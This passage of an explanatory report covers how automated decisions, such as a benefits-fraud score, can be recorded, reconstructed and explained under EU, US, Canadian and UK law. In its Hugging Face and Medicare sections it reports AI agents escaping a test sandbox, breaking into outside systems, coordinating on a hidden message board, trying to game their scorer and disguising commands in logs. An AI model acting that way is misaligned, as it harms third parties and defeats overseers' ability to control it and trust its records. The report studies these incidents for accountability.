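|---|---|---|
| "The model received this file and recommended stopping payments." | The stored record | Yes |
| "It first wrote that two moves in a year were suspicious." | The full chain of thought | Yes, as a report of what it wrote |
| "With the moves in the file, it recommended stopping in 90 runs out of 100. Without them, it did so in 20." | Repeated runs on altered files | Yes |
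| "The concept of dishonesty was active while it read her letter, and removing it changed the recommendation." | Access to the internals and a successful swap | Sometimes |
| "These were its only reasons." | An understanding of the whole calculation | No |

The third statement needs repeated runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce different recommendations. It is the most useful of the five for the claimant's letter because it is true whether or not the chain of thought was faithful.

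At the tribunal, the claimant may ask whether her foreign surname counted against her. Her surname may not appear anywhere in the chain of thought, and the developer can't point to a place in the weights where surnames do or don't matter. It can change the surname, run the file another 100 times and report that the model again recommended stopping in 90 of them. A test of that size could still miss a real difference of up to about eight percentage points. The developer should tell the tribunal this margin, which it could narrow by paying for more runs.

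## What records make it possible to reconstruct a decision?

The developer could rerun the claimant's file with a different surname only because somebody had kept the file and the model. Without both, nobody could answer the tribunal, no matter how good their tools for looking inside models were. The tribunal may also ask who chose the 50% threshold, or whether the officer read the file before she signed, and the model contains no record of either.

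### Recording the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a process reviewable if the people who run it keep records that let others assess all of it, from the decision to buy a system to its effects on people. They take the idea from English administrative law. When an English court reviews an official's decision, it asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right and made the decision herself. It usually doesn't ask whether the outcome was right. English law doesn't generally require officials to give reasons, but a court can check much of this even when an official gave none.

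They divide the process into four stages and twelve steps. The last column shows what the benefits agency might keep.

| Stage | Steps | Records in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | The contract, and the minutes of the meeting that chose a 50% threshold |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which past investigations supplied the training data, and the error rates for different groups |
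| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | A record of each decision, and what happened to the claimant afterwards |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors asked for, what they found and what the agency changed |

Organisations often lack such records because nobody thought to keep them. Cobbe and her coauthors call this "unwitting opacity", and add it to the opacity that Burrell attributed to secrecy, lack of skill and complexity. An agency might log every score for years without recording why it set the threshold at 50%. Patchy records can also mislead. If the agency documents only the model, an investigator will tend to blame the model, even if the fault began with a badly written contract.

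Cobbe and colleagues want the information organisations record to be relevant, accurate, understandable to whoever will demand the account, and no more detailed than that person needs. Their framework helps an agency decide what to write down, but it doesn't prescribe how to build a system that records it.

### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", named after the flight recorder that investigators open after a crash. The device is meant to make robots less opaque, although "black box" in AI usually means a system whose workings are hidden.

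According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), the device would store what the robot senses, the commands it sends to its motors, and relevant data about its internal state, all with the date and time. Like the recorders in aircraft and cars, it would have limited space and overwrite its oldest data. An aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds.

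*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) emphasizes recording the robot's "ethical governor", the part that handles its ethical reasoning, above all else. An investigator could then discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is realistic if the governor follows written rules, because the recorder can store which rule applied. If the governor is a neural network, the recorder will store thousands of numbers, and the investigator will need methods that Anthropic and others are still developing to interpret them. The paper left open what data to record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy. By 2022 the proposal had become a draft open standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022).

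A benefits agency needs to keep each record at least until the claimant can no longer appeal. A crash recorder can overwrite old data because people notice a crash at once, but a claimant may appeal months after her payments stop. Limited access to older records hurt the sub-postmasters, who could look up only their recent transactions.

### One claimant's record

For the claimant with the 80% score, a useful record could fit on one page.

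| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Form due 2 March, received 9 March (post room scan); changes of address on 14 and 15 January (both entered by clerk 31) | Were the facts right, and if not, who made the mistake? |
| Model version | Fraud model 4.2, installed 1 February | Which model scored her, and can someone run her file through it again? |
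| Score | 80% | Did the officer see what the model produced? |
| Threshold | 50%, approved by the agency head in November | Who decided that such a score was enough? |
| Explanation shown | "Form on time: 40%. No changes of address: 30%." | What did the officer know when she signed? |
| Time spent | 45 seconds from opening the file to signing | Did anyone consider the case, or only approve the score? |
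| Action | Payments stopped from 16 March by officer 12 | What happened to the claimant, and who did it? |
| Reason | "Late form, two moves" | Can the officer defend the decision? |

Suppose the claimant tells the tribunal that she moved only once. The record shows that the same clerk entered both moves on consecutive days, which supports her claim. The agency can correct the file and run it through version 4.2 again. If the new score is under 50%, the model would not have flagged her had the file been correct. If the agency had kept only the score and the action, she would have had to prove that a second move never took place.

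Some fields in a record are more informative when read together. The officer's reason repeats what was on her screen, and she signed after 45 seconds, so she probably added no judgement of her own. But she may have read the paper file first, which the software can't measure. If her manager starts ranking staff by how long they take to sign, officers will learn to leave files open without reading them.

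### Sealing the log

The tribunal also has to trust that nobody has improved the record since. A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short string, and a change of one character in the text gives a completely different string. In a tamper-evident log, the computer hashes each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*entry*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>i−1</sub>)

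In a toy version, each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the new entry, and dividing by 97. The starting hash is 0, and the entries are the seconds an officer spent on each of three files.

| File | Original entry | Hash | Altered entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 600 | 18 |
| 2 | 62 | 27 | 62 | 48 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 | 30 | 25 |

If a manager changes 45 seconds to ten minutes, every hash that follows changes too. An auditor who wrote down the final hash, 9, last week will now get 25 and know that something has changed. This toy example is easy to cheat, since 142 in the first row would also give 45. With a real hash function, it is practically impossible to find a second entry that gives the same hash.

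The manager could instead recalculate all the hashes to the end of the log, so the chain gives little protection unless the agency regularly gives the latest hash to somebody outside. Even then, it proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the agency handed over that hash. If the clerk entered one move twice, the log will preserve the mistake. A decision that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain, and an auditor would discover it only by comparing the log with another record, such as the list of stopped payments. A hash also cannot establish that "late form, two moves" was the officer's real reason.

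### When several firms hold the evidence

So far, one vendor has supplied one model, but the agency might use case-handling software from one company that fetches documents from an archive run by a second and sends them to a language model hosted by a third. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (published by the privacy association IAPP, 25 November 2026), Piernot and Ana Jankov argue that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. The EU's AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems, but the agency can't log what happens on another company's computers.

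According to Piernot, companies that connect their software to an AI service often log what they send and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the software retrieved, the settings and thresholds, or any later processing of the answer. In the benefits case, the agency would have the claimant's letter and the recommendation to stop her payments. But it might not know that the software had also retrieved an old fraud report about someone with the same name, which could fully explain the recommendation.

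A provider may also update or replace a hosted model without the agency doing anything, so a system the agency tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Unless someone recorded the change, nobody can tell which version produced the recommendation.

The agency has the most power over which records it can get before it signs the contract. Cobbe and colleagues recommend terms that let a buyer audit its suppliers or compel them to hand over information. They cite an Australian who couldn't find out how an automated system had calculated their rental subsidy, because a third party owned the system and claimed intellectual property in it. If there is a chain of suppliers, the contracts should also require every firm to label its records with the same case number. Otherwise the agency may receive a complete log from each firm and be unable to match them.

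### Getting the same answer twice

With the fraud model, the agency can check the record by running the file through the same version again, because that version gives a file the same score every time. That check doesn't work with a language model that picks its words partly at random.

Developers can switch off the random choice or store the random numbers, but the output can still vary because computers round. A machine that kept only three digits would work out 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 as 101, but 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100, because it would round away each 0.4. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem, and a busy server may add numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing. If two words are nearly tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word.

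The agency therefore has to store the text the officer saw. Rerunning the model can show how often it recommends stopping payments on such a file, as in the surname test, but can't recover what it wrote on a particular day. Even a rerun requires the old version of the model, so the contract should require the provider to keep that version available for as long as claimants can appeal.

### The people in the log

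A record good enough to reconstruct a decision contains a lot about the claimant, including her addresses, her hospital stay and perhaps a neighbour's accusation. It also logs the officer's actions to the second. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording vast amounts of information about decisions raises concerns about surveillance by companies and the state, and that too much information can hide what matters.

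The agency can reduce some of the risk by having the record point to the hospital letter in the claimant's file instead of including a copy, and by logging who opens each record. Deleting personal data from a sealed log is harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain. Agencies usually solve this by keeping the data elsewhere and putting only its hash in the log. When the time for appeals has passed, the agency can delete the data and leave the chain intact. It should also mix a random key into each hash and delete the key with the data. Otherwise, someone could work out a claimant's date of birth by hashing every plausible date until one matched.

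### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, may take thousands of steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack by running them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Agents escaped that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

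Hugging Face had good records of what had happened but didn't know who had done it. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent running on an unknown model had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

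OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company found out. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems that seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies made the connection only by comparing records, nine days after the break-in began. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

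OpenAI could have acted earlier on records it already had. On 27 June an alert led staff to an improvised message board that the agents were using to communicate, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator powers over an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and resumed its cyber tests two days later. It says the leaders responsible for such incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

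Those dated alerts may matter in court. California has sued OpenAI, arguing that the danger was foreseeable and that the company ignored warning signs. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Sài Gòn Giải Phóng article relaying NBC News, reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 of them public. A good internal record can defeat the excuse that nobody could have known, which gives companies a motive to keep poor records.

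### What the transcripts could establish

OpenAI let outsiders study part of the evidence. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

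The investigators could reconstruct much of what happened by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then did it anyway. Their written reasoning may not accurately explain why they acted, but the messages and commands are evidence of what they did.

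Even with all this, the two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for the solutions to their test. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and hoped to trick it into passing them. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check.

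This belief gave the agents a reason to tamper with the records. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made one command appear while a different one ran. All the examples were small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI meant only that no agent had edited a log after the event.

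Other gaps had ordinary causes:

- Individual actions had no timestamps, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because some of the agents' environments had reset. METR thinks it had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had, but couldn't exclude it.
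- Nobody could question the main model again. OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away, even from its own researchers.

A hash chain stored elsewhere would have let METR check whether anyone had changed the message board after 13 July. It wouldn't have exposed the disguised commands, because those entries were already false when the system wrote them. To detect the commands, an investigator needs a separate record from a part of the system that the agent can't reach.

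There was also far too much for three people to read, so they used AI agents to search the transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, so the published account rests partly on that model's judgement. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and in one case it played down an agent's plainly malicious act. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

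### The Medicare portal

A few weeks earlier, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took much longer for anybody to notice this entry. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates from documents the government gave parliament in November.

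| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First access | 11 July | 18 June |
| The victim noticed | By 13 July, when it cut off access | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identified its own agent | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from access to notice | 9 | 84 |

OpenAI had a record of the Medicare access all along, but found it only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. The record went unnoticed for up to 55 of the 84 days between the access and OpenAI telling anyone in Australia. OpenAI then investigated for at least 29 days before telling them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

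The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read it almost 36 hours later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September. Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

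OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Services Australia couldn't take that on trust, so its security team checked the agency's own logs for anything the agent had done that the email left out.

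## What does the law require organisations to know and explain about an automated decision?

Services Australia could check OpenAI's email against its own logs. The benefits agency may have little to check its vendor's claims against, because the vendor keeps much of the evidence about the model. Where the claimant lives determines whether the vendor must share that evidence and how much the agency must then tell her. The European Union has written the most detailed rules but has postponed many of them, so a claimant there still relies mostly on data protection law.

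### From the vendor's files to the claimant's letter

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or whether to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The fraud model is covered because the agency uses its scores to stop payments. A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk, but never if the system profiles people, as the fraud model does by scoring them.

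Before selling the model, the vendor must write technical documentation describing how the model was designed, trained and tested (Article 11). An amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, restates that this file is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify some systems before sale. The Act gives the agency no right to read it. The officer who signs the decision therefore doesn't see the fullest account of the model, which goes to bodies that may never hear of this claimant.

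The model must also be able to log events automatically throughout its life (Article 12). *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the Act's purposes for these logs, which are to identify risks and major modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes do not include reconstructing a decision about a particular person. The Act requires specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. A vendor might therefore comply even if its log held much less information than the one-page record that would help the claimant prove she moved only once.

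The agency gets most of its information through Article 13. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system’s output". The vendor must supply instructions stating the model's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate. These instructions would give the officer part of what she needs before she signs, including how often the scores are wrong.

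The instructions must cover the model's performance on particular groups only "when appropriate", and its ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A vendor whose model can't explain a score may claim the item on explanation doesn't apply. The officer could answer that she can't interpret "80%" without some idea of what raised it, so the model fails the general requirement anyway. The Commission must issue guidelines on these articles, which may settle how much interpretation the law requires.

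According to the text of Article 14 that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the vendor must deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that this oversight is meant to catch risks that remain after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

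Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the agency itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would be hard to argue that the officer had authority if her manager counted every departure from the score against her. The agency must also tell claimants that it uses the system on them, and suspend the system if it has reason to believe that even correct use creates certain serious risks.

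Article 26 requires the agency to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If payments stopped on 16 March, the six months would end on 16 September, possibly before a tribunal heard the appeal. An agency that deleted the log the next day could say it had met the minimum, but it would struggle to argue that the period suited a system whose decisions people can still appeal. The duty covers only logs "under their control", which doesn't include logs a vendor keeps on its own computers.

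The last duty is to explain the decision to the claimant. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives somebody who believes that a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly serious way. The right applies even if an official signed the decision, as long as the deployer based it on the system's output.

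| Duty | Who has to act | Who gets to see something |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (11) | Vendor | Authorities and notified bodies: the design, training and tests |
| Logs (12) | Vendor | Vendor and agency: events in the system's use |
| Instructions (13) | Vendor | Agency: accuracy, limits, and how to interpret scores |
| Oversight (14) | Vendor | Officer: enough to question a score and disregard it |
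| Deployers' duties (26) | Agency | Officer: training; claimant: the fact that the agency uses AI on her |
| Explanation (86) | Agency | Claimant: the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Articles 13, 14 and 26 come closest to crystal-box accountability because they give information to the people who use the system and must answer for using it, but that information is mostly about the model in general. Regulators can find out much more. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office can usually order the company to give access to the system and explain it.

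How far the agency has to explain the 80% is also unclear. It could write that the model gave a high score and the officer relied on it, and claim that this covers both the model's role and the main elements of the decision. The claimant would reply that if the score was the main element, a letter that doesn't explain it leaves out the reason for the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports the claimant's view. It says that Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively, and a claimant can't do that if she is given only a score.

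### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that restated the purpose of technical documentation. It postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their authorities. Articles 11 to 14 and Article 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including the fraud model. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

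Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, shows that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation therefore already exists.

But Article 86 covers only "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that classifies the systems on that list as high-risk is one of the postponed rules. An agency could argue that no such system legally exists until December 2027. A claimant could answer that the list is already part of the Act and that the agency doesn't need a technical standard to tell her what part a computer played. The Official Journal text doesn't settle this. Even if she won, the agency would have to give her an explanation although its vendor doesn't yet have to give the agency any instructions.

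For high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to operators only if the design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This rule for older systems covers the whole Act, so it may also delay the right to an explanation, which weakens the claimant's literal reading.

A system counts as old if the vendor sold even one copy of the same model before the deadline. If the vendor lawfully sold the fraud model to one agency in 2026, it could sell an unchanged copy to another in 2029, and neither agency would have to comply until August 2030. The law sets no final date for systems that only private companies use, so an insurer could keep an old model indefinitely. It would have some reason to, because replacing the model with a readable one could bring the insurer under the rules.

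The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them to take measures to support that knowledge, but not to guarantee that any particular employee reaches a given level. An agency could meet this duty by offering the officer a course on the fraud model, even if she still couldn't interpret a score afterwards.

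### The credit score nobody would explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. The AI Omnibus didn't change the rights the GDPR gives people over automated decisions. In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed amending the GDPR, including its article on automated decisions, but the proposal has not been adopted.

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Three of its provisions matter for the benefits case:

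- Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles, and it must be able to demonstrate that it does.
- Article 22 bars decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where one of these exceptions applies, there must be safeguards, which generally include a chance to have a person look at the case.
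- Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to such a decision "meaningful information about the logic involved" and its likely consequences.

Companies can use the word "alone" to avoid the rule in two obvious ways. A company can have an employee sign each decision, or it can buy the score from another company and say that the other company decided nothing. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the second method in December 2023, in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21).

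SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit bureau. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The Court saw that this would leave her with nobody to ask, because SCHUFA could refuse on the grounds that it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. So the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, which put the duty to explain on SCHUFA, the company that held the evidence. The German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers whose scores were too low.

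The benefits agency probably relies on its model just as strongly, since a score above 50% is enough to stop payments and the officer signed in 45 seconds. European data protection authorities have long said that a person's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the result. But *SCHUFA* would rarely shift the duty to explain to the vendor. The agency runs the model on its own claimants for its own purposes, so it is the controller and must explain the decision. The vendor would be in SCHUFA's position only if it scored people on its own account and sold the scores.

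### What counts as a meaningful explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court considered how good the explanation has to be. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The Austrian authorities ordered the bureau to explain, and it sent her some information. A Vienna court later noticed that this information seemed to describe someone with good credit, so it couldn't explain the refusal.

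The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

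The Court's standard matches several of the tests that an accountable person's own information must pass. The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" rules out handing over the weights. The agency could follow the Court's suggestion almost exactly by rerunning the claimant's file, once without the late form and once without the moves, and sending her a letter with the results. A list of Shapley values would be riskier, because she might mistake each value for the amount her score would have fallen without that factor.

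The Court didn't say that this kind of answer is always enough. If the claimant suspects that the model infers where she was born, she can't find out whether it does from two sentences about forms and addresses, even if both are true.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that national law can't decide in advance whether secrecy justifies refusing access. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

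The forum can therefore see information that the claimant can't. But the Court assumed that the company claiming secrecy had the information. If the vendor never gave it to the benefits agency, the agency can't give it to the judge, and the ruling doesn't excuse the agency for lacking it. Article 5(2) still requires the agency to show that it treats claimants' data lawfully.

The claimant has less protection if the officer really did weigh the case herself. If the agency also relies little on the score, Article 22 may not apply, and the claimant would then lose the firm right to information under Article 15(1)(h). Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap because it also covers decisions that people make with AI's help. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that its practical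 effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders have had to give reasons for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered and include every principal one.

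The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons for refusing credit. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 45 points and the lender scores only two factors.

| | Income | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant's points | 20 | 10 |
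| Average of those who only just passed | 30 | 15 |
| Her shortfall | 10 | 5 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 22 |
| Her shortfall | 5 | 12 |

Her biggest problem is income under the first comparison and time in the job under the second, and the commentary lets the lender choose which comparison to use. This is a simpler form of the difficulty with SHAP's baseline. The lender also doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against her. The applicant still gets a more useful reason than "score too low", because she can check whether her income on file is correct.

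The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons however complex their algorithms are. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain if the guidance were withdrawn. A lender that buys a model it can't explain therefore has to find another way to identify the reasons or stop using the model for credit decisions. Many lenders use readable scorecards or computed explanations to identify the reasons, but the explanation methods that disagree about a fraud score can also disagree about a loan.

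In 2011 two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who understood a model, had no stake in it and had enough influence to get it changed. It also covered models bought from vendors. Banks were to ask vendors for evidence of how they had developed and tested a model, and to test it more thoroughly themselves if the vendor kept the code secret.

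Under that guidance, banks were supposed to understand their models even if no customer complained, which is unusually close to the crystal-box idea. Supervisors replaced it in April 2026 with more flexible guidance that leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so a bank that wanted to use a language model to read loan files would have to look elsewhere for instructions on checking it. Neither version gave customers a right to see anything.

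### California, Colorado and a hearing before the money stops

California's privacy regulator has made rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, a business that makes these decisions must tell people beforehand, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how the system processed their data to reach its output and how the business used that output. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

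The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They do not cover a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble what the officer needs before she signs, and businesses have a good reason to meet them. But a customer whose case gets a proper human review loses the right to an explanation of the machine's part, which is the opposite of Article 86.

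In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, with duties to prevent discrimination and explain adverse decisions. The state postponed the law before it took effect, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires organisations to tell people what role the technology played in an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data and offer human review. Developers must also provide documentation of a system's intended uses and known limits to the organisations that use it.

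These rules would do little for an American benefits claimant, because the credit rules apply to lenders and California's privacy law covers businesses, not public agencies. Her strongest protection comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that a state can't cut off welfare payments without first giving the recipient notice of the reasons and a hearing at which she can dispute the evidence. The agency would have to justify its decision before the payments stopped, when the officer could still correct a clerk's mistake. The Houston teachers relied on the same constitutional guarantee, but the judge in their case made clear that the remedy for a secret model may be to overturn the decision without disclosing how the model works.

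### Canada's rule for buyers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019, and the government revised it in 2025. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using a system, a department must answer a questionnaire about its likely effects, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

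If a Canadian department refuses somebody a benefit in a decision above the lowest impact level, it has to explain how and why it reached that decision. The explanation must cover the system's role, the criteria it applied to the person's data, its output and the main factors behind the decision, so a benefits officer could not just tell the person that the model gave them 80%.

The directive also applies when a department buys a closed system. The government must keep the right to access and test the system, including every released version of the vendor's software, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. It must also be able to let outside experts examine the software, with protection against leaks. A department that follows the directive therefore can't sign a contract that lets the vendor refuse to show a court the version that scored the claimant.

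This right addresses the agency's problem more clearly than anything else in these laws. But it is meant for audits, investigations and disputes, so it helps the department defend a decision more than it helps an officer who is about to sign one. The directive is also an internal government policy that doesn't bind provinces, cities or companies and imposes no fines.

### The United Kingdom after Brexit

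Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally let a computer make serious decisions alone, unless the decision uses sensitive information such as health data. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and have a human intervene if asked.

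The rules treat a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and a signature given after 45 seconds might not count as meaningful involvement. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account, but it doesn't bind them.

A British benefits claimant also has a much older right to reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. If the notice stopping her payments doesn't give reasons, she can generally ask within a month for a written statement of them. Central government departments are also supposed to publish descriptions of the algorithms that significantly influence their decisions, but she can't learn from a public description what raised her score.

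### When the agency must explain and the vendor may refuse

The agency's duties to the claimant often go further than its rights against the vendor.

| Rules | What the agency owes the claimant | What it can demand from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once in force for this system | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | Instructions and help with interpreting scores in general |
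| GDPR, if the decision counts as automated | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Assistance, if the vendor handles her data for the agency |
| Canadian directive | How and why the department decided | Access to every released version, for audits and disputes |
| UK law | Information about an automated decision; written reasons under benefits law | Much the same as under the GDPR |

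Under the GDPR, the help a vendor owes an agency depends on where the model runs. If the vendor hosts the model and scores claimants on the agency's instructions, the vendor is a processor. Its contract must require it to help the agency answer people's requests, as far as possible, and to submit to data protection audits. If the agency installs the same software on its own computers and the vendor never touches a claimant's data, the vendor isn't a processor and owes no such help. The agency can therefore have fewer legal rights to an explanation when it runs the model itself, even though that arrangement seems more open.

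The AI Act has a similar gap further along the supply chain. If the vendor builds its product on another company's language model, Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the vendor will get. The Omnibus added fines for companies that break this rule. The agency has no equivalent right against the vendor. It receives instructions for use that describe how the model behaves in general, but nothing in the Act obliges the vendor to explain why the model gave one claimant 80%.

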